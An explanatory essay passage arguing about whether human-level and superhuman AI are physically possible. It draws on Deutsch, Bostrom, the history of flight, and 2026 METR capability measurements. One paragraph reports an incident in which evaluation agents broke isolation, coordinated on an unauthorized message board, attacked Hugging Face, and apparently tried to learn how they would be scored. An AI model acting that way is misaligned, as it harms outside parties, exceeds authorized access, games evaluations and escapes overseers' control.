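Some systems are hard to simplify, especially those with opponents trying to be unpredictable. Repeated corrections also require continuous access to the system and the means to act on it, and an AI that people keep isolated has neither. An agent with both can control a system for much longer than it could predict the system's behavior.

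## What human brains and existing AI systems prove possible

People dig wells, catch pinballs and redirect spacecraft without being able to predict everything that could go wrong, using brains that weigh about 1.4 kilograms and run on about 20 watts. Billions of these brains pursue goals in many fields, from cooking to chemistry, so no law of nature can forbid an object of that size and power from doing so. The comparison between AI and perpetual motion is weakest here, because nobody had ever seen a working perpetual-motion machine, so the laws of energy didn't have to be consistent with one. The argument relies only on abilities that people have shown, so it holds even if LeCun is right that humans aren't truly general.

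### What birds proved about flight

A similar argument once applied to airplanes. Birds are heavier than air and they fly, so no law could forbid heavier-than-air flight. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch recalls in *Constructor Theory* (2012) that people still argued over whether airplanes were possible. He thinks such disputes have so far reflected the participants' intuitions more than fundamental physics.

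In 1901 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb made the skeptics' one good point, that engineers couldn't simply scale up a bird. A bird twice as long, wide and tall weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area. Each square meter of wing must then support twice the weight, so the bird has to fly about 1.4 (√2) times as fast, which takes about 1.4 times as much power per kilogram. Newcomb thought a flying machine able to carry a person would need a new metal or a new force.

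The heaviest flying birds weigh less than about 20 kilograms, while the Wright brothers' 1903 airplane weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot. By the same rule, a bird that heavy would need about 1.6 times as much power per kilogram as an 18-kilogram one. Muscles might not have been able to supply that much power, but the airplane's gasoline engine could.

Birds proved that flight was possible, but not that a machine could carry a person. Similarly, human brains don't by themselves prove that a machine can think as well as a person, or that anything can think better.

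### From brains to machines

Closing the first gap requires assuming that brains obey ordinary physics and that their abilities don't depend on their material. Dembski rejects the first assumption when he attributes human creativity to transcendent sources. Cochlear implants provide some evidence for the second, although nobody has yet replaced the brain cells that do the thinking. An implant does the work of thousands of sensory cells in the inner ear with a microphone, a processor and about twenty electrodes, and many deaf people who have one can follow a phone call.

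Deutsch, who helped found quantum computing, makes a stronger argument in an Aeon essay, available in abridged form from the Oxford Martin School (2012). He starts from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with the right program and enough time and memory can imitate any physical object as closely as one likes. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do whatever a brain does.

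*Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, remarks that Deutsch could have made his point just by saying that if brains can think, machines presumably can too. But brains show only that some arrangement of matter can think, whereas the universality of computation implies that a computer with the right program can.

In an excerpt in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch says he proved universality in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation. The proof depends on the known laws of physics, so someone who thinks brains use unknown physics, as Penrose does, can reject it.

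The condition about time and memory also matters, because exactly simulating quantum particles gets exponentially harder as their number grows. In practice, a program would have to leave out most of the brain's physical detail. Universality doesn't guarantee that a simplified simulation would still think, although it would be surprising if thinking depended on the exact state of every atom.

### Lawful but out of reach

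In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch defends a more general principle, that people can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid, given the right knowledge. If nobody ever performs some task, the obstacle may be a lack of money or knowledge, which people could overcome. But if the obstacle would remain no matter what people learned, that fact would itself be a law of nature, so the task would be forbidden.

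Fallible Pieces' blog post *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* acknowledges that this principle can sound like a tautology, because it seems to mean that people can solve a problem if they know how. The post defends the principle as a claim that there are no barriers to knowledge apart from the laws of physics. But the principle can't show that superintelligence is possible, because an undiscovered law might forbid it.

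Deutsch imagines a device that could go on existing if it were already there, but that nobody could ever build from the materials nature supplies. He counts the device's task as impossible, even though physical law allows the device to exist. Human-level AI is therefore possible in his sense only if a suitable program exists and people have some way of finding it. Van Rooij and colleagues deny that people have any such way.

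Evolution produced brains without foresight. Deutsch argues that the information needed for human intelligence must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and he thinks it plausible that AI researchers are missing only one idea. The entire human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, although a growing child also gets a lot of information from its surroundings.

However, evolution's success doesn't show that the search was easy. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, the people who wonder about it will all live on planets where it did, so they would see that evolution had succeeded whether the search was easy or hard. Progress in building AI is better evidence about how hard the search is for engineers, who can borrow ideas from the brain and don't have to wait for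 random mutations.

### Supersized machines

Deutsch doesn't believe a machine could surpass people in every sense. The blog Psybertron quotes a remark, apparently his, that the idea of beings who are to us as we are to animals is "a belief in the supernatural". He thinks people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. His interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast objected that more than a fifth of American adults in one literacy survey couldn't do basic tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. The interviewer asked whether such people could have created the theory of quantum computing, and doubted that anyone can easily expand a brain's memory and speed.

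Even if Deutsch is right, his claim covers only what people could eventually understand. In the Aeon essay, he writes that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. A machine could have a similar advantage over the best chemists even if it understood nothing that they couldn't eventually understand.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies arguments from human universality, among others. The paper, dated April Fools' Day, offers seven proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a human. One is that humans already have "universal largeness", because anyone who wants to be taller can stand on a chair or on another person's shoulders.

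In another proof, which resembles Landgrebe and Smith's argument, they claim that engineers will never build anything bigger than an adult human because biologists can't fully explain how a fertilized egg grows into one. In a third, they argue that "human-level largeness" has no meaning because it could refer to height, weight or volume. For the last proof, they combine quantum mechanics with Gödel's theorem, then call the remaining details too technical for a general audience. They concede in a footnote that lamp posts appear to exceed human size, but only "in narrow dimensions".

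The joke provides a quick test for impossibility arguments. If an argument works just as well when "intelligence" is replaced with "size" throughout, it also proves that cranes can't exist, so it must contain a mistake. Guerzhoy tested the Ingenia theorem in much the same way, by replacing human behavior with labels on photographs. The conservation of energy passes such tests because it doesn't forbid a waterwheel, a battery or a clock driven by air pressure.

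The test exposes flaws only in arguments that would work equally well for other subjects. Penrose's theory includes a specific claim about how brains think, and replacing thinking with size would produce a different claim, so refuting him takes evidence about brains. Size is also much easier to compare than intelligence, so the satire doesn't settle every dispute about what "smarter" means.

In 2024, Gwern had an AI model write a sequel that applies the joke to the Rubik's cube, which machines had already mastered. *On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers* argues for 23,000 words that machines will never solve the cube as well as people. Robots can solve one in less than half a second, while the best human times are around three seconds.

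### Three ways to surpass people

Refuting bad arguments against superintelligence doesn't show that it is possible. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three ways a system could surpass human intelligence. It could think faster than people, consist of many minds working together, or think better.

Exceeding the brain's speed requires no new physics. Signals travel along nerve fibers at no more than about 120 meters per second, and through optical fibers at about 200 million meters per second. If a machine can reproduce human thinking, faster hardware could run the same steps sooner. But speed might not be enough for every task. In 1993, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years, would produce any human insight.

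Running many copies of an AI doesn't require new physics either. Educating a chemist takes more than twenty years, and each new chemist has to start from the beginning. A program with the same skills could be copied onto as many computers as its owners could afford. Ten thousand copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 years of human work in one year. But if the copies all had the same blind spots, adding more of them wouldn't help with problems the first couldn't solve.

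Human institutions can already do what none of their members could do alone, such as design every part of an airliner. A large group of fast, human-level AIs might therefore outperform any human team at work where more time and more workers help. A superintelligence would have to think better than people do to solve problems that the best people could not solve however long they worked.

Human brains show that a modest physical change can make a large difference in thinking ability, since they are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and consist of similar cells. They don't directly prove that anything can think better than the best humans. But they have to fit through the birth canal and work with slow nerve cells, and neither limit applies to a computer. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the best human brains were also the best minds that physics allows, so anyone who places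 the limit at human level needs to give a reason.

### Diminishing returns and slow experiments

A skeptic can accept all three routes and still expect them to achieve little, because thinking is only part of most projects. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes into thinking, and suppose that an AI thinks s times as fast as the people it replaces. If nothing else changes, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

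1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster (s = 1,000), a project that is half thinking goes only about twice as fast, and one that is 90 percent thinking goes about ten times as fast. If a drug takes ten years to develop and seven of those go into experiments and trials, development would still take seven years even if the thinking were instant.

The formula assumes the AI runs the same experiments people would. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail, so an AI that chose drugs twice as likely to succeed would need half as many trials for each success. It could also run more experiments at the same time, but a five-year trial would still take five years.

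Ideas can also become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But chips kept improving because companies kept adding researchers. As with Dettmers's rule about exponential resources, growing resource needs slow progress without ruling out any particular level of capability. Diminishing returns affect how far AI will get and how soon, but they would rule out superintelligence only if the gains added up to a fixed maximum below it.

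### What AI systems could do in 2026

Existing AI systems provide another kind of existence proof. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks these estimates for models from 2019 onward. METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had built by early 2026, at 16 hours or more, but it considers results above 16 hours unreliable because its set of tasks contains too few long ones.

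The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also publishes a horizon for 80 percent success, which is always much shorter and more useful for deciding which tasks to leave to an AI without review. Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon was about four hours.

Equal jumps on the scale can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. A system could therefore increase its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

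In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

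An incident in July 2026 showed AI systems pursuing a goal over several days. During a cybersecurity evaluation, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation would score them. The incident doesn't show that the agents could pursue goals equally well outside computing.

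Any law that limits AI has to allow everything AI has already done, including playing chess better than the best humans and completing programming tasks that take a skilled person many hours. These results can't rule out a limit at higher levels of ability, for instance on the kind of judgment that METR's new tasks require.

### Reliability and the pace of research

AI is much less reliable at everyday work than the time horizons might suggest. In November 2026, Naam estimated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeeded 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The horizons he extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

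Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. Naam argues that a large gap remains even after accounting for this, because benchmarks favor tidy tasks with results that a computer can check. Longer jobs also give an agent more chances to fail. An agent with an 80 percent chance of completing each task in a ten-task job will complete all ten only about 11 percent of the time, unless someone catches its mistakes.

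OpenAI's agents improved at research tasks between March and October, but they still failed at many of them, and people remained central to the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied with the kind of work. In one breakdown, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

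AI progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up, whereas one would expect it to slow down if AI were approaching a barrier. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which researchers used mainly as an assistant.

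The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away. Naam instead cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The cause matters for forecasts because companies can't increase their spending at the same rate forever.

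The evidence from Anthropic also has serious gaps. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the scores came from tasks with easily checked answers, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.
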